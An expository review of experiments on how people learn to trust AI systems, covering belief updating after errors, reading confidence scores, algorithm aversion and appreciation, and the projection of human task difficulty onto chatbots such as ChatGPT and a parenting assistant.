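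Suppose a person believes an AI system has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task. Even if the learning rates for errors ($\alpha_{\text{bad}}$) and successes ($\alpha_{\text{good}}$) are equal, an error moves that belief four times as far as a success, because the gap between belief and outcome is 80 points instead of 20. If $\alpha_{\text{bad}}$ is higher than $\alpha_{\text{good}}$, the person is giving errors more weight than surprise alone would explain.

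The good/bad-news model fitted best in 26.1% of the 656 blocks, second to the model in which nothing changes (35.5%). That share includes any blocks with more weight on successes, so it is not good evidence of a bias toward errors. Ten reports are also too few to identify the right model reliably. When the researchers simulated people who followed the good/bad-news model, their procedure recognized only 40% of them. When they added five more candidate models, the good/bad-news model's share in the real data dropped to 13.4%.

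### Learning to read a confidence score

Many systems state how confident they are, so users also have to learn how that confidence relates to accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied this with 200 online participants, who each completed 50 trials. Participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that verdict. They judged whether the AI was right or wrong and found out immediately. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so watching them didn't help, and participants could do better than chance only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

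The AI was right half the time in every condition, but the researchers varied the confidence that came with right and wrong answers. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
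| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned quickly, and by the end an AI that always overstated its confidence hardly hindered them. At first, participants in the overconfident condition believed 62% of the wrong answers. In the last ten trials they believed 19%, about the same as in the standard condition.

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which a participant turns the AI's stated confidence $c$ into a perceived accuracy $v$:

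$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is *baseline trust*, which raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every level of confidence, and $w$ is *confidence sensitivity*, or how much a change in the score affects perceived accuracy. After each answer, the participant compares the result (1 or 0) with $v$ and shifts $b$ by a fraction of the difference. That fraction is the learning rate. The shift in $w$ also depends on the AI's stated confidence and is zero at 50%. Each participant has separate learning rates for right and wrong answers, so comparing the two rates shows which kind of answer they learned more from.

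| Condition | Baseline trust, after an error | Baseline trust, after a success | Sensitivity, after an error | Sensitivity, after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Underconfident | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Errors had more weight than successes on baseline trust in the overconfident condition and less weight in the underconfident condition, where the difference was larger. If a participant gave an answer an 80% chance of being right, an error by the overconfident AI would lower baseline trust by 0.37 and a success would raise it by 0.06. That ratio is about six to one, compared with the four to one that surprise alone would give. With the underconfident AI, the two shifts would be nearly equal, at 0.11 and 0.10. The learning rates for errors and successes were closer together in the standard and reversed conditions.

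Li and Steyvers conclude that people give most weight to the most informative feedback, which counts against the idea that they have a fixed habit of overweighting errors. Informative feedback includes a confident mistake, which reveals overconfidence, and a hesitant correct answer, which reveals underconfidence. The rates for sensitivity also fit this conclusion, since the overconfident AI typically made its errors at a confidence near 50%, where errors are weak evidence of how much the score matters.

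I'd be wary of reading the rates too literally, however.

Each participant saw only one kind of AI and couldn't have known on the first trial which answers would be most informative, yet the model gives each person fixed rates for all 50 trials. Trust had to fall in the overconfident condition and rise in the underconfident one. The model would need a high rate after errors to reproduce a steep fall, regardless of what participants were paying attention to.

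The reversed condition was much harder. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the answers correctly in the last 20 trials. In the reversed condition, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. The cutoff is rough, since a person guessing at random would pass it about 13% of the time.

Both groups started out believing that higher confidence meant higher accuracy. The learners reversed this belief, ending with an average sensitivity to confidence of −2.15. The non-learners ended at 0.01, so they had mostly stopped using the score without discovering that it worked backwards. They adjusted their baseline trust in the AI at rates similar to the learners', but their learning rates for sensitivity were far lower, at 0.04 against 0.14 after correct answers and 0.015 against 0.50 after errors.

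### Five confident errors

Li and Steyvers's AI behaved the same way throughout. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a reliable system goes wrong for a while and then recovers. Players saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system and its confidence in each. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their decision, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

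One group saw ten answers with sensible confidence scores, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more sensible ones. Their average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a control group that never saw the five confident errors. The first group also judged fewer answers correctly (78% against 89%). Comparing each player's bets before and after the five errors gives a drop of 1.4 cents.

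Correct answers could also lower trust. Another group saw five correct answers given with 10% to 40% confidence, and these players bet less than the control group, though the effect was smaller. After the bad stretch they earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for the players who had seen confident errors and 5.2 for the control group.

More errors didn't always lower the bets more. A single confident error lowered them by 0.5 cents, which could have been chance. Three errors lowered them by 0.8 cents, five by 1.4, seven by 1.2 and nine by 0.9. But earnings kept falling, from 4.0 cents per question after five errors to 2.9 after nine.

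The bets were slow to recover, or didn't recover at all. Players who saw five errors bet an average of 5.4 cents up to the 40th question and 5.3 cents after it. Dhuliawala and colleagues see this as lasting damage to trust, but some of the caution was justified. In the sensible stretches, about a quarter of the answers had a confidence of 70% or more, and all of those were right. By the 15th question, a typical player had seen two or three right answers and five wrong ones at that level of confidence. By the 60th, the player had seen about 14 right and five wrong.

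A player who kept that count would expect about a third of the confident answers to be right after the bad stretch, and about three-quarters by the end. In the control group, all the confident answers were right. So the bets should have risen after the bad stretch while staying below the control group's for the whole game, but they didn't rise.

The players got better at judging the answers, from 86% correct up to the 40th question to 90% after it, but still kept their bets low. This makes the bets a doubtful measure of belief. Wins and losses were the same size, so a player who wanted to maximize her expected winnings should have bet the full ten cents whenever she thought her decision was more likely to be right than wrong. Yet even the control group bet less than seven cents on average after the 40th question. A smaller bet may reflect a dislike of losing money as much as a lower opinion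 of the AI.

Trust can recover after an error. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who saw how the AI's predictions turned out generally came to trust it more over time. When following the AI had left them worse off than their own judgment would have, their trust dropped on the next question, and their performance suffered too. These analyses were exploratory and had no Bayesian benchmark, so we can't tell from them whether the drops were too large. But the results fit the pattern the benchmark predicts for a fairly accurate system, with many small rises in trust and an occasional sharp fall.

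### Slow to learn and hard on errors

People can update too little after every answer and still give errors too much weight relative to successes. Suppose the student at 80%, again with a belief worth ten answers, moves 60% of the Bayesian step after an error and 30% after a success. A bad itinerary lowers her belief by 4.4 points instead of 7.3, and a good one raises it by 0.5 points instead of 1.8. She underreacts to both, but the error counts eight times as much as the success, when it should count four times as much.

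We can't detect this from a single slope. The slope of 0.52 that Biswas and colleagues found could come from people who move about half a step after every result, from people like the student, or from people who underreact mainly to errors.

The difference matters in the long run. A user who is equally slow after errors and successes reaches the right belief eventually. A user with the good/bad-news rule may never reach it. If the system is right with probability $q$, her belief settles on average at:

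$$b^*=\frac{q\,\alpha_{\text{good}}}{q\,\alpha_{\text{good}}+(1-q)\,\alpha_{\text{bad}}}$$

With equal rates, this is $q$. If her rate after errors is twice her rate after successes, she ends up believing that an assistant with 80% accuracy is right only 67% of the time, and more experience doesn't correct her estimate.

The standard condition in Li and Steyvers's experiment allows a rough check of whether people give errors extra weight. When the AI reported 50% confidence, it was right half the time. By the model's average values, participants initially gave such an answer a 65% chance of being right, and after 50 trials they gave it 57%. If they had given errors extra weight, they should have ended up below 50%. They were still a little too trusting, as one would expect of people who started out too trusting and learned slowly. However, they had only a cent at stake on each answer, and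 people may react differently to an error that ruins a holiday.

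## Whether people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's

Suppose a friend plans the student's trip and sends her to a museum on a day it is closed. She will probably ask him for help again, but if her AI assistant makes the same mistake, she may go back to planning her trips alone. Psychologists call giving up on the machine *algorithm aversion*, but they use the term for several different things.

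### Aversion, dislike and disappointment

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* compares definitions of algorithm aversion. Some scholars use the term only when the algorithm is recognizably the best option, while others include any basic disapproval of algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses the term even more loosely, counting every rejection of correct AI advice, and reports rates of 45.1% for the general public and 44.4% at the US Military Academy. Rejecting correct advice is underreliance, but people can do it because they doubt one particular answer, without disapproving of algorithms in general.

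In the narrow sense, algorithm aversion means abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it does better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) use the term in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* for people's failure to use superior algorithms "after learning that they are imperfect". This differs from a general dislike of machines, which would appear before the machine had made any errors.

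A steep fall in trust doesn't establish aversion either. *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* warns that it may be rational calibration, since an error should lower a high expectation more than a low one. The student judges the assistant more harshly than her friend only if she lowers her opinion of it more than she would for a person she had expected to do just as well, or if she stops using it while still expecting it to do better than he would.

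### Betting against the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the five studies that made the idea well known. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read application data about past students, such as test scores and essay quality, and forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

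The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results. Another made 15 forecasts and saw how those turned out. A third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

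Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves. But people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat them. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly reduce their willingness to bet on themselves.

Two other studies had participants rank US states by the number of departing airline passengers. They bet on a single forecast, which paid $1 for the exact rank and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Another study used the admissions task again but had people choose between the model and an earlier participant.

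Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen both forecasters with people who hadn't seen the model. Their test statistics set an upper limit on how far the share betting on the model fell:

| Study | Alternative to the model | Extra error of the human forecasters | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, 361 people | Own forecasts | 15% | 41 points |
| Admissions, 354 people | Another participant's forecasts | 15% | 24 points |
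| Airlines, 410 people | Own forecasts | 97% | 13 points |
| Airlines, 1,036 people | Own forecasts | 90% | 16 points |

The actual falls were within a tenth of these limits if between 30% and 70% of the people in each comparison bet on the model.

The effect was smaller where the model's lead was larger, although the tasks also differed in other ways. In the smaller airline study, the fall among people who had seen the model win could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). The researchers had found weaker results in some of their earlier, similar studies, so they repeated this one with 1,036 people and found a clear fall.

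Some apparent aversion to the model is confidence in oneself. In the remaining study, 206 people saw both forecasters and then bet under one of three pay rules. Those who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the actual result were less likely to choose the model than those under stricter rules. They were more confident in themselves (3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67) but no less confident in the model.

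### What people had expected

People in the control groups expected far too much of the model. In the larger airline study, they thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right.

| Exact ranks out of 50 | Model | Participants themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of people who had seen no forecasts | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Estimate of people who had seen both | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual number | 6.0 | 2.2 |

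Among people who had seen both, the estimates for the model and for themselves were each 48% lower, but still much too high. By this measure, the estimate for the model fell by more points only because it had started higher.

Another measure from the same study suggests that people did judge the model too harshly. People in the control group thought the model would miss by an average of 5.1 ranks. Seeing the model's forecasts made people's estimates less accurate: those who had seen both forecasters thought it would miss by 6.5 ranks, although the forecasts they had just seen missed by only 4.4. They correctly estimated their own average miss at 8.3 ranks. The smaller airline study doesn't show the same pattern. People who had seen both forecasters in that study estimated a smaller miss for the model than the control group did (6.1 ranks against 7.5), though the difference could have been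 due to chance.

Even the harsher estimates don't explain why people bet against the model, since on average they still expected it to do better than they would. In the larger airline study, some participants thought the model more likely than themselves to make perfect forecasts. Of these, 45% of those who had seen it perform still bet against it, which fits the narrow definition. But 37% of those who hadn't seen it perform did the same, so seeing its errors accounts for only eight percentage points.

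Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. This suggests that people need a reason to prefer the model, and that they lose that reason when it makes errors. But the researchers asked about beliefs only after participants had bet, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify their choice.

### Preferring the algorithm

The opposite finding is *algorithm appreciation*, or giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had participants make an estimate, read some advice and revise the estimate. They measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

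$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their guess. Everyone was told "163 pounds", but half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average. Reliance on the advice was measured as the fraction of the distance a person moved toward it, so someone who went from 143 to 153 pounds scored 0.5. The average score was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. Participants also relied more on the algorithm when forecasting the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how a stranger would rate a potential date (0.38 against 0.26).

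Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give *less* weight to the algorithm.

Logg and colleagues argue that the two papers don't contradict each other, because their own participants didn't see how accurate the algorithm had been. When they used the airline task from the 2015 studies, again without showing any results, 88% of participants bet on the algorithm over another participant, and 66% over themselves. In Dietvorst and colleagues' own studies, people who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it or had no clear preference. People seem to start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see errors, so the two effects are partly connected. But Logg and colleagues also cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people kept favouring a computer's advice after seeing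 it go wrong.

Algorithm appreciation extends to language models. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students estimated how much of a news article a human had written. They gave more weight to advice from ChatGPT than from other students. Whether they gave more weight to ChatGPT or to linguistics experts varied between rounds of the experiment.

Meta-analyses find only a small general dislike of AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average difference of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. At that size, a random response to a human would be more favourable than a random response to an AI about 56% of the time. They argue that the resistance depends strongly on context and is often a product of how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which covers more than 160 studies,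 found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment, such as forecasting a product's sales, according to MIT Sloan.

Researchers disagree about whether a good record makes people less resistant to AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalyzed a study that had reported a general preference for human medical providers. They found that patients preferred the human only when both had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it did better. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* cites research in which evidence of good past performance did little to reduce resistance. These general preferences don't show how people would react to the same error from an AI and from a person.

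### The same record from an AI, a person and dice

Dietvorst and colleagues write that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after seeing both make "the same mistake". But in their studies the algorithm and the humans made different mistakes, and the humans' were larger on average. A direct test would compare how people judge an algorithm and a human with identical records.

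In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. They told some participants that the sequences were an AI model's stock predictions, others that they were a human's, and others that they came from dice, where a roll above a hidden threshold counted as a success. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. One of these decisions, chosen at random, earned them £0.75 if it was correct. The researchers excluded the fastest and slowest participants, leaving 810.

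Half of the sequences contained five or six successes, and the other half were mirror images with two or three. The main measure was how much more often a person counted on the next outcome after mostly successes than after mostly failures:

| Source of the sequences | Difference |
|---|---|
| Human forecaster | 61 points |
| AI model | 56 points |
| Dice | 30 points |

In Herold and colleagues' regression, the odds that a participant would count on the human after mostly failures were 17% lower than for the AI. If people judged a machine's errors more harshly than a person's, those odds should have been higher for the human. After mostly successes, the odds were about 11% higher for the human than for the AI.

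The gap between human and AI may not be real. A simple comparison of participants' averages found no significant difference (p ≈ 0.19). The regression did find one, but it assumes that everyone with the same source reacts equally strongly to success, which can overstate the certainty of a result. Neither analysis found an extra penalty for the AI.

The experiment leaves out some things that matter in ordinary use. Participants knew that each sequence might come from a different AI model or person, so they could not become disappointed with one adviser over time. They also saw only lists of outcomes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out that users can learn more about an adviser's competence from open conversation, but that it also exposes them to rhetoric and appeals to authority.

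Another result in Herold and colleagues' data looks more like algorithm aversion. At the end, participants chose whether an AI or a human would supply one more sequence. Weighted by group size, the reported shares choosing the AI were about 82% among those who had seen dice, about 82% among those who had seen the human's sequences, and about 57% among those who had seen the AI's sequences. Seeing the AI's record seems to have made people less willing to use it, while seeing the human's identical record made no difference.

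This could happen even if people didn't hold the AI to a harsher standard. Because every sequence had a mirror image, participants saw exactly as many failures as successes. If they had expected an AI, but not a person, to pick stocks better than a coin toss, the same record would have disappointed them only in the AI. The researchers didn't measure these prior expectations. Very few people wanted the human anyway, so that share had little room to fall.

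Other research is mixed. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Renier and colleagues as evidence that people lose trust in algorithms more quickly after errors, however severe the errors are. But *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports that a human adviser's errors affected trust and willingness to use the adviser again more than the way an AI took part in the advice did.

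### Machines that repeat errors and people who learn

Judging machines more harshly could still be sensible. One argument is that a machine's error is likely to happen again, while a person's may be a lapse. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a stronger form of this belief, the "perfect automation schema". People who hold it expect a machine to be flawless and take any error as proof that something is fundamentally wrong with it.

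Herold and colleagues' participants didn't behave that way. They relied on the AI about 80% of the time after sequences with two or three failures in eight. The results also don't fit well with the milder belief that machines are consistent. People who believed that would treat an AI's successes, as well as its failures, as better evidence of what comes next, so their expectations should follow an AI's record more closely than a person's. But participants reacted to the AI's record no more strongly than to the human's, and perhaps a little less. The effect of successes coming late in the sequence instead of early also didn't detectably differ between the AI and the human.

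The other argument is that people learn from their mistakes. Participants in four studies by Dietvorst and colleagues thought, on average, that humans were better at this than the model. On a scale where 3 means the two are equally good and 5 means the human is much better, average ratings for learning from mistakes ranged from 3.7 to 3.9. Ratings for getting better with practice were nearly the same.

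Participants in the study with three pay rules rated themselves well above the model at learning from mistakes, but they barely improved with feedback. Everyone made 15 forecasts with feedback and then ten more for money. Their average error was 29.1 percentiles in the first round and 28.6 in the second, while the model's was 22.6 in both. Fifteen forecasts may be too few to learn a noisy task, and a real admissions officer would have years. Still, the feedback gave participants no reason to count on improving.

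The belief may still affect how people treat machines. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* cites one study in which showing people that an algorithm could learn changed how they reacted to it, and another that identifies learning from mistakes as a way to reduce aversion. If the student thinks her friend will check the opening hours next time and the assistant won't, she has a reason to forgive only him. She could test that belief by asking them both to plan another trip.

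## Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

If the student's friend can plan a three-week rail tour on a tight budget, he can surely look up when a museum opens. When the student expects the same of her AI assistant, she is *projecting human difficulty*, which means expecting the AI to succeed at tasks that people find easy and fail at tasks that people find hard.

Predicting what an AI can do from how hard people find a task works only if abilities are nested, so that anyone who can do a harder task can also do an easier one. The tasks that are hard for people also have to be hard for the AI.

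### What an easy failure implies

Suppose that 20% of answerers can solve neither of two questions, 40% can solve only the easy one, and 40% can solve both. Nobody can solve only the hard one. Before the student sees any answers, she should expect a random answerer to solve the easy question 80% of the time and the hard question 40% of the time. One answer then changes her expectation for the other question:

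| Question she sees answered | Question she is wondering about | Before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Hard | Easy | 80% | 100% | 67% |

If 20% of people can solve neither of two questions, 40% can solve only the easy one, and 40% can solve both, then half of those who solve the easy question can also solve the hard one. Those who fail the easy question can't solve the hard one either. Everyone who solves the hard question can solve the easy one. Of the 60% who fail the hard question, two-thirds can still solve the easy one.

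So when the question is easy, an error moves her belief four times as much as a success does (40 points versus 10), but when it is hard, an error moves her belief less than a success does (13 points versus 20). BERT's predictions for the colour and chemistry questions followed the same pattern.

The four-to-one ratio comes from the 80% success rate on the easy question, just as it did when the student updated a single belief of 80%. Nesting determines how large the changes are but doesn't affect their ratio. If the two skills were unrelated, 32% of answerers would solve both questions, and her beliefs wouldn't change. The 40% in the example is the largest overlap that these success rates allow, so someone who believes in nested abilities draws the strongest conclusions possible.

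Real people guess and make slips, so strict nesting is too strong an assumption even for them. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) uses a softer version called the Ability Model. Each answerer has one level of ability and each task has one level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success on a hard task is better evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is better evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one.

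For example, say an unfamiliar AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one solves 98% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones, and a weak one solves 80% and 20%. If the AI fails an easy question, the chance that it is strong drops from 50% to 9%, but if it fails a hard one, the chance drops only to 27%. Solving an easy question raises the chance from 50% to 55%, and solving a hard one raises it to 78%.

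None of this is a mistake if the difficulty levels are right for the AI. Projection enters when the student uses human difficulty in their place. In the model, the difficulty she perceives for the AI is a weighted average:

$$\tilde{\delta}^{A}=\lambda\,\delta^{H}+(1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

Here $\delta^{H}$ is how hard the task is for people, $\delta^{A}$ is how hard it really is for the AI, and $\lambda$ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this by modeling a person who starts with human difficulty as her best guess and has a noisy impression of what is hard for AI. The noisier her impression, the larger $\lambda$ should be, so on this account it is sensible to project when she knows little about AI.

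### Predicting ChatGPT's maths answers

To test whether people project human difficulty onto AI, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice maths problems from TIMSS, an international test for schoolchildren. They defined a problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong, based on an average of about 41 answers per problem. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.

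Participants then solved ten problems each. For each problem, 911 of them estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved it, and the other 222 estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had.

| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success of a random person | about 85% | about 30% |
| Actual success of people | about 95% | about 21% |
| Expected success of ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
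| Actual success of ChatGPT | about 80% | about 80% |

People overestimated ChatGPT's performance on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. For each extra percentage point of human difficulty, they expected ChatGPT's success rate to fall by about a third of a point and a person's to fall by two-thirds of a point.

The gentler slope could mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto AI, or that they project it fully but think AI is better at maths. Dreyfuss and Raux favour the second explanation, because the most optimistic tenth of those predicting a person's answers had almost the same slope as the people predicting ChatGPT's. This is weak evidence, because anyone who puts most answers near 100% will have a fairly flat slope, whatever they believe about difficulty.

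Participants' beliefs explained only 0.2% of the variation in which problems ChatGPT solved, compared with 39% of the variation in people's results. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the human result for each problem is an average over dozens of people, while ChatGPT's is a single right or wrong answer, which is harder to predict.

In the next part of the experiment, each participant estimated the chance of success on a hard problem, saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different problem, and revised the estimate. The other problem was either very easy or very hard for people. The regression estimates imply the following differences:

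| | Extra rise after a hard success, compared with an easy one | Extra fall after an easy failure, compared with a hard one |
|---|---|---|
| Person (231 participants) | 16 points | 11 points |
| ChatGPT (about 810 participants) | 13 points | 5 points |

All four differences are in the direction the Ability Model predicts. The result for failures is the better test of projection because participants always had to predict performance on a hard problem. Success on a hard problem was therefore evidence from a similar problem, and people could have given it more weight for that reason alone. Similarity should also have made failures on hard problems count for more, yet people reacted more to failures on easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that these opposing influences may explain why the effect for failures was smaller. That effect was also less certain, with a standard error of about two points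 on the five-point difference for ChatGPT.

Only about a quarter of the participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers had ever used an AI system. The experiment took place in late 2023, and people with more experience may have a better idea of which tasks are hard for AI.

Errors on easy tasks damaged trust in machines before chatbots, though. In two experiments published in 2006, psychologists had people look for targets with the help of an automated aid. The aid either missed some targets that people could easily see or erred only on trials that were difficult for people too. Errors on easy trials undermined trust in the aid.

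People also seem to expect AI to make the choices that people would make. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### Sixty results later

A single result gives people little chance to discover that they are wrong. So Dreyfuss and Raux ran another experiment in which participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a random person, and saw whether their pick succeeded. Half the problems were "blue", which people solved 78% of the time, and half were "green", which people solved 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants decided who should solve ten more problems of each colour.

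The best decision is to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI, which yields an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI yields 13.2, and giving everything to people yields 10.1.

Someone who projects fully will never settle on the best decision, however many results she sees. She believes that a single level of ability determines who does better at everything, so if the AI beats people on green problems, she concludes that it also beats them on blue ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that she ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing.

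The error can be worked out for a curve that exam designers commonly use, in which ability $\theta$ and difficulty $\delta$ give the probability of success $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta-\delta$$

Suppose the student sees the AI solve 66% of each kind of problem but keeps assuming that it finds hard what people find hard. Her best-fitting estimate of its ability then implies success rates of 90% on blue problems and 42% on green ones. The first is 24 points too high and the second 24 points too low. Since 90% is more than 78% and 42% is more than 23%, she gives all the problems to the AI and sees no reason to reconsider.

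To vary the amount of projection, the researchers changed how they presented the AI. They introduced it to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For 58 others, the instructions called it a "black box" and described it without any human references. In the Morgan group, 34% gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group (p = 0.016). Fewer participants made the best decision with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%; p = 0.046).

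The evidence that the black box improved decisions is fairly weak. An earlier sample of 309 people also gave everything to the AI less often when it was a black box, but didn't make the best decision more often. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which colour of problem was harder for people. They then tested the smaller sample, labelling the blue problems as grade-school level and the green ones as high-school level.

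The participants' beliefs also raise a problem for the claim that projection persists:

| | Blue problems (easy for people) | Green problems (hard for people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's actual success | 66% | 66% |
| Belief about Morgan, at the start | 89% | 79% |
| Belief about Morgan, after 60 problems | 71% | 70% |
| Belief about the black box, at the start | 75% | 63% |
| Belief about the black box, after 60 problems | 61% | 65% |
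| Belief that full projection would produce | 90% | 42% |

At the start, both groups expected the AI to do 10 to 12 points worse on problems that people find hard. By the end, the Morgan group expected almost no difference, and the black-box group expected the AI to do slightly better on the hard problems. Average beliefs were close to the truth and far from 90% and 42%. The group as a whole had largely stopped projecting human difficulty onto the AI, though some individuals may still have been doing so.

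A third of the Morgan group gave the AI everything, perhaps because the choice hardly mattered by the group's own estimates. At the end, the group thought people solved 72% of blue problems and Morgan 71%. The black-box group put people at 69% and the AI at 61%, which makes the best decision much easier to see. The black box may therefore have helped by lowering expectations of the AI, and not only by making people project less. Dreyfuss and Raux found that the difference between the groups barely changed when they adjusted for beliefs at the start, but beliefs at the end are more relevant to a decision made at the end.

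Participants who thought well of Morgan on blue problems also tended to think well of it on green ones, even at the end, whereas this link disappeared for the black box. This suggests that people saw Morgan as having one general level of ability. But the AI had the same success rate on both colours, so people were not wrong to give it similar estimates for both.

### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

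Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no measured difficulty, but users do notice whether an error is one that a person might make. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the user's and displays the answer to it. People have checked all of the prepared answers, so a typical error is a good answer to a different question.

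For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but a person could plausibly talk about installation after mishearing the question, whereas someone who talked about baby food would seem not to be listening.

The researchers went through about 2,200 real conversations and used parents' ratings to find five suitable pairs. In each pair, both users had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers, but one misunderstanding was much more reasonable for a human to make than the other. The researchers then recruited 905 people who had young children or were expecting or planning to have them. Everyone saw the same three good answers followed by two useless ones, which reflected reasonable misunderstandings for 451 participants and unreasonable ones for 454.

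The unreasonable errors lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable errors did, and lowered their trust by 75% more. When participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. In the following three weeks, about six people in the first group (1.3%) and 15 in the second (3.3%) used it. These counts are small, so the difference in link choices is much stronger evidence than the difference in use.

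Dreyfuss and Raux consider the harsher reaction misguided, because Dewey is highly accurate overall despite its strange errors. Participants could not have known this from five conversations. A strange error could well be a sign of a worse chatbot in general, and an experiment with only one chatbot can't show whether it is. The experiment does establish that users judge an AI by how human its errors look, even when the errors are equally useless.

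There is also a practical reason not to judge strange errors so harshly, which is that they are easier to notice than plausible ones. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food knows at once that something has gone wrong, but is much more likely to believe a wrong answer that a sensible person might have given.

### Whether AI finds the same tasks hard

Moravec's paradox is the decades-old idea that computers often do well at what people find hard and badly at what people find easy. ChatGPT's record on the TIMSS problems seems to fit it, but Dreyfuss and Raux also tested two other models, and the results differ.

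ChatGPT's fitted success rate falls by roughly 7 percentage points from the easiest tenth of the problems to the hardest tenth, which could be chance. GPT-4's also falls by roughly 7 points, but from a much higher starting level. The rate for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, falls by about 22 points, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. Participants had expected ChatGPT's rate to fall by about 24 points. That is much steeper than its actual decline but close to Bard's, although participants would have overestimated Bard's overall success rate.

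The experiments show that people expect AI to find hard what people find hard, but whether this misleads them depends on the model. The researchers say that the ChatGPT results came from an older model and don't support a general claim about AI.

Larger comparisons find that human and AI difficulty are only loosely linked. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared several families of language models and found that questions that are easy for people are also easier for the models. But making the models larger and training them to follow instructions did not produce a range of easy questions on which users could rely on them. Those models are now old, and newer ones make fewer errors. The distinction still matters because doing better on easier questions overall is not enough for nesting, which requires that a system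 that solves hard questions doesn't fail easy ones.

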